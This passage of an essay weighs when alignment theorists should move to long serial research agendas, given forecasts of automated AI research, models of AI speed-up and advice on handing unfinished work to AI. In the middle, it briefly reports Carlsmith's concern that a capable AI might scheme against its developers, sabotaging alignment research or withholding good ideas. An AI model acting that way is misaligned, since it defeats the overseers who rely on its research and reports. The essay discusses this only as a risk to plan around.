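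Having to run experiments one after another could also favour theory. AI developers have to wait for training runs, while someone working on the definition of a goal mostly has to think. If AI thinks 15 times faster but experiments take as long as before, theory speeds up more than capabilities research. AI might then finish a long agenda within the window, whether or not human researchers had moved to it. Theory's advantage shrinks if it needs experiments of its own or if people have to judge each step.

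The one-time jump in coordination mainly helps parallel alignment research; for example, thousands of agents could quickly divide up tests of a model's behaviour. That supports the premise that AI will do the parallel work people leave undone, but it gives no reason to expect a higher k.

AI copies may also be poor substitutes for independent teams. Trammell notes that current AI copies have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Ten AI copies that all favour the same agenda would lack the advantage that ten independent teams had in the earlier example. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones if they invest in it.

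AI can also speed up research through better judgement, since a theorist who chooses better definitions needs fewer attempts. But the evidence so far concerns experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI with human experts at judging experiments and estimates how quickly this skill, often called research taste, improves as AI becomes more capable. When that estimate replaces one forecaster's assumption in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the share of simulations in which better taste alone causes runaway progress rises from 51% to 88%. If taste in experiments improves first, capabilities research accelerates and leaves less time for serial alignment research, while theorists may get little help.

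Researchers could test some of this directly. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work. A similar experiment with alignment problems could show whether theory reaches that point at a smaller group size than interpretability or control does. It would be harder to run, because a theoretical result such as a new definition can't be scored the way training efficiency can.

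### The same four years, with and without early help

The example that came out as too late in the previous section can show how abruptness affects the case for moving. In that example, automated research is four years away and the window is one year (S = 12, c = 1, W = 1, k = 5).

In that example automation arrived abruptly, and the three serial years from people and five from AI fell four short.

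Now suppose that the speed-up rises evenly from 1 to 5 over the four years, and that AI assistance speeds up serial work as well as parallel work. After t years, the researcher works at 1 + t times today's pace. She still loses the first year to switching, but she averages 3.5 times today's pace over the next three, so she completes 10.5 serial years of work before automated research arrives. Adding AI's five serial years brings the total to 15.5, which is more than enough.

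Gradual help changes the latest useful start, L in the previous section's formula, for a two-year window too:

| Window (W) | Latest start if automation is abrupt | Latest start if automation is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years ago | 1.3 years from now |
| 2 years | 1 year from now | 2.6 years from now |
| 3 years | none needed | none needed |

With a one-year window, a move that would have been too late becomes well timed, and with a two-year window the researcher can wait longer before moving. Gradual automation therefore makes serial work more feasible, but not always more urgent.

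Gradual automation also weakens an objection from the previous section. Under abrupt automation, moving now changed the outcome only if the window lasted between 1.8 and 2.4 years. Under gradual automation, it does so for any window between 0.3 and 2.4 years. That range is about two years wide instead of seven months, so whether moving now makes a difference depends less on the exact length of the window.

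The same is true if nobody knows how long the agenda is. With S spread over 1 to 100 years as before and a one-year window, moving now raises the chance of success from 35% to 45% if automation is abrupt, and to 60% if it is gradual.

Assuming an even rise may overstate the total, since AI progress often looks more like steady percentage growth. If the speed-up grows from 1 to 5 by a constant percentage each year, more of the help comes late and the total falls to 13.7 serial years, which is still enough.

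The comparison also keeps the arrival date of automated research fixed, although gradual help would presumably speed up AI companies too. If that made automated research arrive a year earlier, and the speed-up rose from 1 to 5 over three years, the total would be 12.3 and the agenda would barely finish. If automated research arrived two years earlier, the total would be nine and the agenda would fail.

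The problem is much larger if AI assistance speeds up only parallel work before automated research arrives. AI might write a theorist's code and check her proofs, while she takes as long as ever to see why a definition fails and think of a better one. She then completes three serial years in four calendar years, for a total of eight again. Less parallel work is lost when she moves, because AI does what she leaves behind, but the agenda still fails. If AI is no faster than people at serial work even during the window, the total is only four.

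The move can be worthwhile even if assistance speeds up serial work less than parallel work. With a one-year window, people need to supply seven serial years. If their speed-up rises evenly, it has to reach about 3.1 by the end of the fourth year. A rise to 2 would give 9.9 serial years in total, which is too few.

Some evidence suggests that AI is gradually taking over longer pieces of work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports on a sample of individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent. By May 2026, 80.6% had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one estimated at more than eight hours. These figures measure what people requested, and Codex may not have completed all of it. They also don't measure whether anyone completed a series of dependent research steps faster.

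### Preparing for later researchers

How abruptly automation arrives affects what today's researchers should try to do, as well as how much they can finish. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued this in 2022 in terms of takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. If takeoff is fast, the danger may never look much more obvious than it does now, and few people will have joined the effort before AGI arrives. In that case, those already working on alignment should try to solve the problem themselves.

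If takeoff is slow, weaker AI systems will show many of the same problems before more powerful ones do, and companies will assign many people to work on them. Today's researchers are then collaborating with a larger group of later researchers. Today's researchers should try to predict what that group will neglect and do preparatory work on it.

Under a gradual takeoff, others may well neglect serial theory. A company with a misbehaving product is likely to fund tests and fixes, but extra staff can't make up for starting a serial agenda too late. Under a fast takeoff, nobody else will do the parallel work either. If all of today's researchers moved to theory, they would leave urgent experiments undone for an agenda that might be too long to finish. The case for dividing labour between people now and AI later is therefore weaker when automation is abrupt, even though the need for human research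 is greater.

Shlegeris's argument for preparatory work assumes that later researchers will have time to use it. Joe Carlsmith worries in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that help from automating other sciences may come too late in an intelligence explosion, when AI is already rapidly improving AI. Companies have strong reasons to automate capabilities research first, and much of it has clear numerical scores to train on. They may put little effort into automating other sciences until most of the explosion is over. The methods they would develop for judging AI's work in those sciences could help with alignment, but there would be too little time left to use them.

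AI also might not be able to do research that is hard to judge until it becomes more capable in general. Carlsmith fears that such a system would be more likely to scheme, or secretly work against its developers to gain power. A scheming system could sabotage alignment research or withhold good ideas, so an alignment team would get fast results that it could not trust.

The example shows how much a delay would reduce the total. Suppose AI can do capabilities research after four years but becomes useful for alignment theory only halfway through the one-year window. People complete three serial years of work before the window and another half-year in its first half. AI then adds 2.5 years, for a total of six. An outside observer could call the automation gradual because AI had been taking over more work for years, but the theorists would have received help abruptly and late.

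Carlsmith also mentions the opposite mistake, in which people could spend precious time trying to get safety research out of AI systems that are not yet good enough, when one more improvement in capability would have made the job much easier. He still thinks automating alignment research deserves great effort, because human researchers are slow and scarce. But he wants developers to slow capabilities work even if the automation succeeds, because he thinks a frantic burst of alignment research during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

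The most useful evidence for someone deciding whether to move is how quickly theorists who already use AI are progressing. In the gradual example, they should get through successive steps twice as fast after one year and three times as fast after two. If AI drafts their proofs and runs their experiments but they still take as long as before to get from one failed definition to the next, the abrupt case is the better guide, however quickly AI is improving at other tasks.

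## Whether unfinished human work helps later AI researchers

A theorist who starts a 12-year agenda today will probably hand it over to AI researchers unfinished. Its value then depends on what they can do with a partial theory, which the simple model leaves out.

### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that some alignment research can deserve priority even if people would need decades to make it practical and powerful AI is only years or months away.

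AI researchers will need directions, and people can only point them towards problems that people can describe. Research done now lets people describe more of these problems. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda is enough to write a prompt asking AI to develop it. Without this groundwork, people will have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to study.

On this view, people who spend a few years on theory understand the subject better and so can give better instructions. Nesov mainly has in mind agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), since interpretability and control may well be useful soon anyway.

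His argument requires a period when AI can do good alignment research and people can still choose what it works on. If that period lasts a few weeks, there will be little time to use even an excellent prompt. The argument doesn't require any chance of long timelines.

Kabir Kumar, a reader of the essay, suggested a more accurate title would say that the value of long-horizon research under short timelines lies in prompting future AIs. Under that narrower claim, a theorist shouldn't keep her reasoning in her head for years, as she could if she expected to finish the work herself, because an insight she can't explain is worth very little once she hands the work over.

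### Who will put AI to work on the agenda

Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI workers will pursue an agenda only if an AI company's leaders, or AI agents the leaders defer to, direct them to it. If the leaders don't respect an agenda, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, and the human work on it will have been wasted. He therefore wanted researchers to put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely shared theory of change (an account of how the research would reduce the danger). He acknowledged that AI agents might see the value of an unpopular agenda and persuade the leaders to support it.

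Jurkovic also argued that there may be a period when AI is very good at engineering but poor at managing research. Companies will then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and are less likely to hire a theorist with no recognisable credentials. He advised researchers to postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easy. He noted that this conflicts with the need for recognisable credentials, because engineering-heavy results may be the easiest for outsiders to appreciate.

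John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, disagreed with Jurkovic about who would decide what AI researchers work on. He argued that several companies have plenty of computing power and none stays far ahead for long, so outside researchers need only one of them to sell access to its best models. They could then run whatever agenda they like, and he thought they should prepare by learning to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep far more of their computing power for themselves once AI could automate research. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their strongest models, for instance because the models had become too useful for cyberwarfare. He wrote that as progress accelerates, a 90-day delay in access could come to equal the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

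A shortage of chips threatens a serial agenda less than lack of access to the best models does. Running thousands of copies of a model would help little, so an outside theorist can manage with a small share of the world's chips, but she still needs a model good enough to do the work. Jurkovic's advice about credibility therefore matters most if companies withhold their best models, and much less if Wentworth is right that somebody will always sell them.

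### Objections to giving AI a head start

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thought that short timelines make long-horizon research about 10 times less useful. Researchers who work on deep theory have less time for monitoring, interpretability or governance, and Nesov's argument doesn't establish that theory is the better use of their time.

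The factor of 10 is a guess. If it is right, a theorist who expects short timelines should continue her work only if it would be worth more than 10 times her best alternative under long timelines. She should drop work that would be worth only three times as much, for example.

Segerie's second objection was that agent foundations may be the wrong direction for research. AI researchers who start from a flawed theory might entrench its mistakes and do worse than they would with no theory. He suggested giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about method or verification.

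He also suspected motivated reasoning. People who have invested years in theory want reasons to think it still matters, and Nesov's argument gives them one just as short timelines may undermine the others. That is a good reason to look for evidence other than theorists' own estimates of how useful their notes will be, though it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

Other readers doubted that anyone could trust the AI receiving the notes. One thought people should be slower to hand over research to AI when it is hard to explain or judge, because they have less reason to assume good faith from AI than from a human colleague. Much of agent foundations is hard to explain or judge. The same reader concluded that when AI assistance is close, people most need a way to verify an approach and some information about whether it can ultimately work.

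### Adding to AI's work or multiplying it

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, offers two models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* that explain much of this disagreement. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI does more, and the project succeeds if the total is large enough. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers, and their ability to direct and judge the work limits progress. Better human understanding then makes all the AI labour more productive. He roughly estimated that research experience built today would be worth ten times as much in output at crunch time.

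The simple model is additive. The following example uses invented numbers to compare it with the multiplicative model. Suppose the same agenda takes 12 serial years, and a theorist gets three productive years before automated research arrives. In the additive model, her three years are added to the total. In the multiplicative model, suppose 10% of AI's work goes in a useful direction if nobody has prepared, and 30% if she has. To keep the example simple, her years affect only this percentage and are not also added to the total.

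| Serial years from AI | Additive total, without her and with her | Useful years in the multiplicative model, without her and with her |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 and 13 | 1 and 3 |
| 50 | 50 and 53 | 5 and 15 |
| 200 | 200 and 203 | 20 and 60 |

If AI supplies only 10 serial years, the human researcher's work determines whether the agenda succeeds in the additive model, but it is too little to matter in the multiplicative one. At 50 years, AI contributes so much that her work makes no difference in the additive model, but in the multiplicative model the agenda succeeds only because of her work. At 200 years, the agenda succeeds in both models with or without her work.

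In the additive model, her work is decisive if AI supplies between 9 and 12 serial years. In the multiplicative model, the range is 40 to 120. Its upper end is three times its lower end, while the additive range's is only a third higher, so the serial years AI supplies are much more likely to fall within it when a researcher has forecast AI's speed poorly. But the range also starts higher, and to supply 40 serial years AI would need a window of eight years at five times the human pace, or 16 months at 30 times.

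In the multiplicative model, a flawed theory could also do harm. If the theorist's mistakes lower the useful share from 10% to 5%, AI's 200 serial years yield 10 useful years instead of 20, and an agenda that would have succeeded without her work now fails.

Treating 90% of AI's work as lost is problematic because AI can start ten copies in ten directions at once. Wrong directions would then waste only parallel labour, which is plentiful, rather than serial time, and human guidance about where to begin would be worth much less than the table suggests. People could still help by naming a direction that all the copies overlook because of their shared biases. Someone would also have to recognise the right theory if the ten copies returned with ten different ones. Human understanding may therefore stay valuable longer for judging results than for choosing where to start.

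How long the multiplicative model applies depends on how long human judgement stays scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), AI's effect on a field likewise depends partly on the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI as a tool that augments scientists but does not fully automate their work. That assumption suits the multiplicative model, but it would no longer hold if alignment research were fully automated. Once AI can judge theories as well as people can, human understanding adds to AI's contribution instead of multiplying it.

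One participant in the discussion of Gietelink Oldenziel's models expected this to happen quickly. The participant argued that the main bottleneck would soon be the danger of deploying stronger models at all, rather than a theorist's skill as a supervisor. Work on scalable oversight would let people use those models sooner, which would help whichever agenda they favoured. The reply was that nobody can say when oversight has made a model safe enough, because expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from 0.0001% to 99%, and narrowing that range requires the theory in question.

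The 2026 essay *Does AI speed up research?* describes a third possibility, in which AI is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. It estimates that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but that running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. If alignment theory is like this, no amount of AI labour can replace the missing insight, and people help most by breaking a problem into steps that AI can reach.

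### What happened when AI took over human projects

Mathematicians have already handed unfinished work to AI, mostly in formalisation, which means translating a proof into code that a computer can check. In March 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began using Lean, a programming language for proofs, to formalise Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system called Gauss did the final stages in February 2026.

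The team had prepared a blueprint, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) attributes Gauss's success to almost two years of human planning and creative work. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, the AI then finished the eight-dimensional case in five days and the much larger 24-dimensional case in two weeks.

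By contrast, the AI model that formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took an older route than the human project had chosen. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million and five years to formalise much of a modern proof. His post *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, describes how an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof in 11 days, following an exposition from 1995. Buzzard still has work to do, because he had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's shared library and to write a guide that helps people explore the modern proof.

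Buzzard's project may have helped the AI. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a brief news summary, mentions files adapted from the project but doesn't report how much they helped. Anthropic's earlier failed runs helped a little. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that they supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

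The two cases suggest that a detailed plan for one route loses value quickly as AI improves, while shared definitions and libraries stay useful longer. They can't show that AI would do as well with an unfinished theory of agents, because in both cases people had finished the mathematics years before and the computer could check every line.

A smaller result is closer to the theorist's situation. *A Lean-Certified Proof of $K_8(4, 2) = 23$* (2026) shows that, with an eight-letter alphabet, 23 is the smallest number of four-letter words needed for every possible four-letter word to differ from at least one of them in at most two places. AI tools suggested the problem but could not prove the answer by searching unguided. The author then restated it as a question about graphs, and AI helped to work out the supporting steps. The restatement made the AI's labour useful, as the multiplicative model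 predicts.

*Pando* (2026) suggests the opposite. An AI agent spent about 25 hours developing interpretability methods and received 22 messages from people, none of which directed it to any of its nine breakthroughs. In the most useful message, a person told it to try more radical approaches when it was stuck on small changes. But the agent could measure whether each new method was better than the last, which a theorist trying to define a goal usually can't do.

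### Preparing people for the final years

In 2021 Eli Tyre asked how to prepare for "final crunch time". He started from the claim that most alignment work will happen in the last years or months before AGI, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Earlier research would then matter mainly by helping that later work, and Tyre wanted to know what else would help it. His ideas included securing access to the relevant AI systems, practising with AI research tools and learning to think steadily when the stakes are very high.

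These preparations suit a theorist who expects to supervise AI. One contributor to the discussion of the additive and multiplicative models found language models useful only for questions whose answers the contributor almost knew already, because the models usually gave wrong but convincing answers first. A theorist who has spent three years watching definitions fail is better able to catch such answers. But much of that ability stays in her head, so the project loses it if she leaves the field or has no access to the AI doing the work.

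### What to hand over

A theorist should therefore write down as much as she can, in a form a stranger could use. She should begin by explaining the open problem, why it matters for alignment and what would follow from solving it. The sceptical company leaders Jurkovic describes need this explanation as much as the AI does.

A test of success may be the most valuable item, because it lets AI try many approaches without waiting for a person to judge each one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, wants to understand neural networks "mechanistically". It admits that it can't clearly define that word, but it has set a precise target, which is to estimate certain properties of a network to within a given error and more efficiently than by random sampling. Finding this target took years of serial thought, but many people or AI copies can now work on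 it at once, and ARC calls the resulting research extremely parallelisable. For example, one academic can extend the method to transformers, the networks behind current language models, while another tries it on Turing machines, a mathematical model of computation.

The theorist should record why each definition changed. If the third definition of a goal replaced the second because of a particular counterexample, an AI that is given only the third may simplify it back into the second. She should also mark which claims she has proved, which she believes but hasn't proved, and which depend on a definition that might change. A blueprint does this for a proof. Doing it for an unfinished theory would let AI discard a faulty part and keep the rest, which partly answers Segerie's worry about flawed foundations.

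Published papers usually leave out failed approaches. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a record of such failures on five machine-learning tasks. These agents made a useful first move sooner on all five than agents without the record. Their final scores were higher on three tasks but lower on the other two, where the record seems to have kept a capable agent too close to what others had tried. Theorists should therefore explain why an approach failed and under which assumptions, so that a stronger researcher can tell when to try it again.

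General advice seems to transfer badly. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), AI agents estimated physical quantities using a simulator with some of its physics wrong. Telling them to be less confident did not help. When told to find conditions in which the simulator was accurate and rely on data from there, they solved some tasks, but not those that needed a further spatial argument. Agents may also be unable to use detailed help. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents had to reproduce human improvements in training a small language model. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The best hints raised one model to about 46%, but another did worse with hints, apparently because it turned complicated instructions into faulty code. Both models are now old, so a theorist writing for later systems can include more detail.

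In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), prepared references improved agents' results in 20 comparisons, worsened them in 15 and made no difference in one. The agents opened only 5.4% of the references they received, so a researcher can't assume that later AI researchers will read her unfinished work. The essentials should fit into the prompt, with the full record available separately.

A theorist can find out whether her notes work before research is automated. She can give them to a current model that has never seen the project and ask it to state the open problem, apply the test of success to a new proposal and explain why an abandoned definition failed. Where it goes wrong, she can check whether her notes include the missing step.

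## Forecasts of the arrival date and of what follows

Forecasters usually predict events close to automated alignment research rather than automated alignment research itself. For example, they predict when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers or do every job that people now do remotely. These events could be more than a decade apart, so a forecast is of little use unless the event is defined.

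### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The shortest detailed timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over coding and then AI research in the course of 2027. The group follows three milestones:

- An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
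- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

The superhuman AI researcher is the closest of these to the arrival date, but it is not an exact match. A company might prefer AI researchers because they are superb at improving models, even if they are poor at working out what a goal is.

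The group's views changed a lot during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group's forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

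Then METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation of Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

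They reached similar dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does gave late 2027, and people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May.

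This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share inputs. The METR investigation influenced the group more than any other source, and outsiders can check only part of it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted these would overturn the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown.

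OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may miss it, according to the news-summary site The Gentle Light.

Forecasters change their minds more often than a researcher can change careers. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. Someone who had planned in August for four years of theory would have found by November that the new median left less than half that time.

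### What time horizons measure

Many of these forecasts started from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are about four months.

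METR has almost run out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, discusses its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the software tasks would take a person longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR has since said it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

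As a rough extrapolation, if horizons double every four months, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 becomes a one-year horizon (2,000 working hours) in mid-2028. Starting from the ends of the confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate gives dates between October 2027 and December 2028. If horizons go back to doubling every seven months, the date moves to mid-2030. With a one-year horizon, AI would still fail half of the one-year tasks.

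Forecasters also disagree about what horizon is long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

Cotra's discussion of long tasks also implies that a one-year horizon in 2028 would be good evidence that AI can do parallel alignment research, but much weaker evidence that it can do serial research. Several people can't usefully split up an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a software project that would take one person a year is mostly a collection of shorter jobs that a team can do at the same time. If AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might split much larger projects into pieces of that size. Measured horizons could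 then rise sharply even if no AI had become better at long chains of dependent steps. Cotra's one candidate for a real year-long task is a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture for a year before breaking through, which is close to what a theorist in agent foundations does.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that METR's trend holds even for ordinary work. METR needs tasks that a computer can score as passed or failed, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones people meet in their jobs. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks at work than the benchmarks imply. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

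His data don't directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. But that estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, so the same preference for tidy tasks could have inflated it.

### Slower forecasts, and different events

In 2025, before she joined METR, Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely. In early 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of that year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

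Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and he gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance. He estimated that such AI would earn around $20 trillion a year. The chip-maker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but he expected growth to slow as it did for internet companies after 2000. Growth has not slowed so far. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 106% in a year to $96.2 billion, which is in line with the seven-to-eight-year extrapolation.

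The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AGI later still. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that their median date is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. 80,000 Hours describes the institute's panel as 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and people with a strong forecasting record. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

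| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | AI replaces a company's programmers | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Cotra | 2025 | AI beats every expert at remote tasks | Probably early 2030s |
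| Ord | March 2026 | AI could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI can do all remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |

Some of the 23-year gap between the earliest and latest dates in this table comes from differences in definitions. An AI could be an excellent alignment theorist but a poor head teacher, in which case automated alignment research would exist before AGI as the institute defines it. So even if the panel is right about 2050, theorists may have less than 24 years before AI can do their work.

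Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Erdil and Lifland differ by almost two decades about roughly the same event. Erdil doesn't expect AI to automate AI research much earlier than other remote work, because he thinks a researcher's job is full of messy detail that people forget when they picture it as coding and reasoning.

### How long the window could be

Fewer people have published estimates of the window than of the arrival date, although the window has more influence on the latest useful start. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will exist before 2028. They expect the superhuman AI researcher during 2027, so there is a substantial chance on their forecast that the window will last only months. Cotra described a default path of perhaps 12 months from automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence. She hopes that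 AI can be used for safety work, which would need a window of at least six months to a year, and she said that this fails if the transition takes days or weeks.

Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated a roughly 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Suppose transformative AI is G years beyond automated research at today's pace, and automation makes capabilities research r times faster. The window between automated research and transformative AI is then W = G/r years. In that time, automated researchers complete kG/r serial years of alignment work, where k is their serial speed-up, as before.

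The effect of a short window on a serial agenda depends on whether theory speeds up as much as capabilities research does. If both speed up equally, AI theorists can do the same amount of serial work before the window closes, however fast research goes. For example, if the gap is three years at today's pace and both kinds of research go ten times faster, the window lasts less than four months, but AI theorists still get three years' worth of serial work at today's pace. If capabilities research goes ten times faster and theory only twice as fast, they get about seven months' worth.

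Other researchers doubt that such an acceleration will happen. Erdil put the chance of a tenfold speed-up from software alone in the next decade at about 10%, because he expects AI researchers to run short of real-world data and chips for experiments. He conceded that his arguments were "not very strong". Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that AI improving itself would probably not set off an explosion. He thinks a lot depends on whether progress comes from many small tweaks, which current models may manage, or from rare creative ideas, which they have not yet produced.

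In September 2026 a paper led by Tom Cunningham argued that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. METR's November estimate is compatible with that, because AI could double the pace of progress once and the pace might then stay doubled. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next one by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. More than 20 researchers took that possibility seriously in a separate paper, also published in September. According to Exame, the paper included tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

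The arrival date and the window are probably linked. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons why a later arrival should mean a slower transition. First, AI can improve its own software faster than it can design better chips, and it can design chips faster than anyone can build factories, so an early explosion would rely on software improvements. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, automated research arrives later and progress after it is slower too.

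This link weakens the case for moving to serial work now. An early arrival tends to come with a short window, which makes the move too late, and a late arrival with a long one, which makes it premature or irrelevant. That leaves fewer outcomes in the middle, where moving now is well timed.

### Three profiles

The formula for the latest useful start, L = A − c − (S − kW), can be applied to these forecasts. Only the forecasts vary, while the agenda's length (S = 12), the time lost to switching (c = 1) and AI's serial speed-up (k = 5) keep their assumed values. Arrival dates (A) are counted from December 2026.

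| Profile | Arrival (A) | Window (W) | Serial years from AI | Latest start (L) | Verdict on moving now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 1 year | 6 months | 2.5 | 9.5 years ago | Too late |
| Early and slow | 1 year | 3 years | 15 | none needed | Irrelevant |
| Late | 19 years | 2 years | 10 | 16 years from now | Premature |

The early and fast profile resembles the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. The early and slow one combines their arrival date with Ord's doubts about an explosion. The late one uses Erdil's median.

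If automated research is a year away, moving to a serial agenda now doesn't help, however long the window is. The researcher spends the whole year switching, and by then AI can replace her. The agenda succeeds only if AI has at least the 2.4 years it needs to finish it alone. Someone already working on the agenda can contribute a year of work because she doesn't have to switch. If the agenda could take anywhere from 1 to 100 years, as in the earlier example, her year raises the chance of success in the early and fast profile from 20% to 27%. So if Lifland and colleagues are right, the people who should be doing serial research are mostly those already doing it.

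The late profile depends much less on the window. Even if AI gave no help, the latest start would be six years from now. The forum user who reposted Erdil's essay drew the same conclusion, writing that timelines like his would give serial agendas such as natural abstractions (the study of which concepts different minds would converge on) time to work.

Cotra's forecast falls between the profiles. If automation is abrupt, with automated research five years away and a one-year window, people supply four serial years and AI supplies five, which leaves the agenda three years short. If AI's speed-up in serial work instead rises evenly from 1x to 5x over those five years, the researcher could wait almost two and a half years and still finish. Under Cotra's dates, the choice depends on how much AI helps theorists before it replaces them.

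If automated research arrives at the end of 2035 and the window lasts one year, moving now is well timed, because the latest start is a year from now. With a two-year window, which fits a slower transition better, the latest start is six years away.

### What a pause adds

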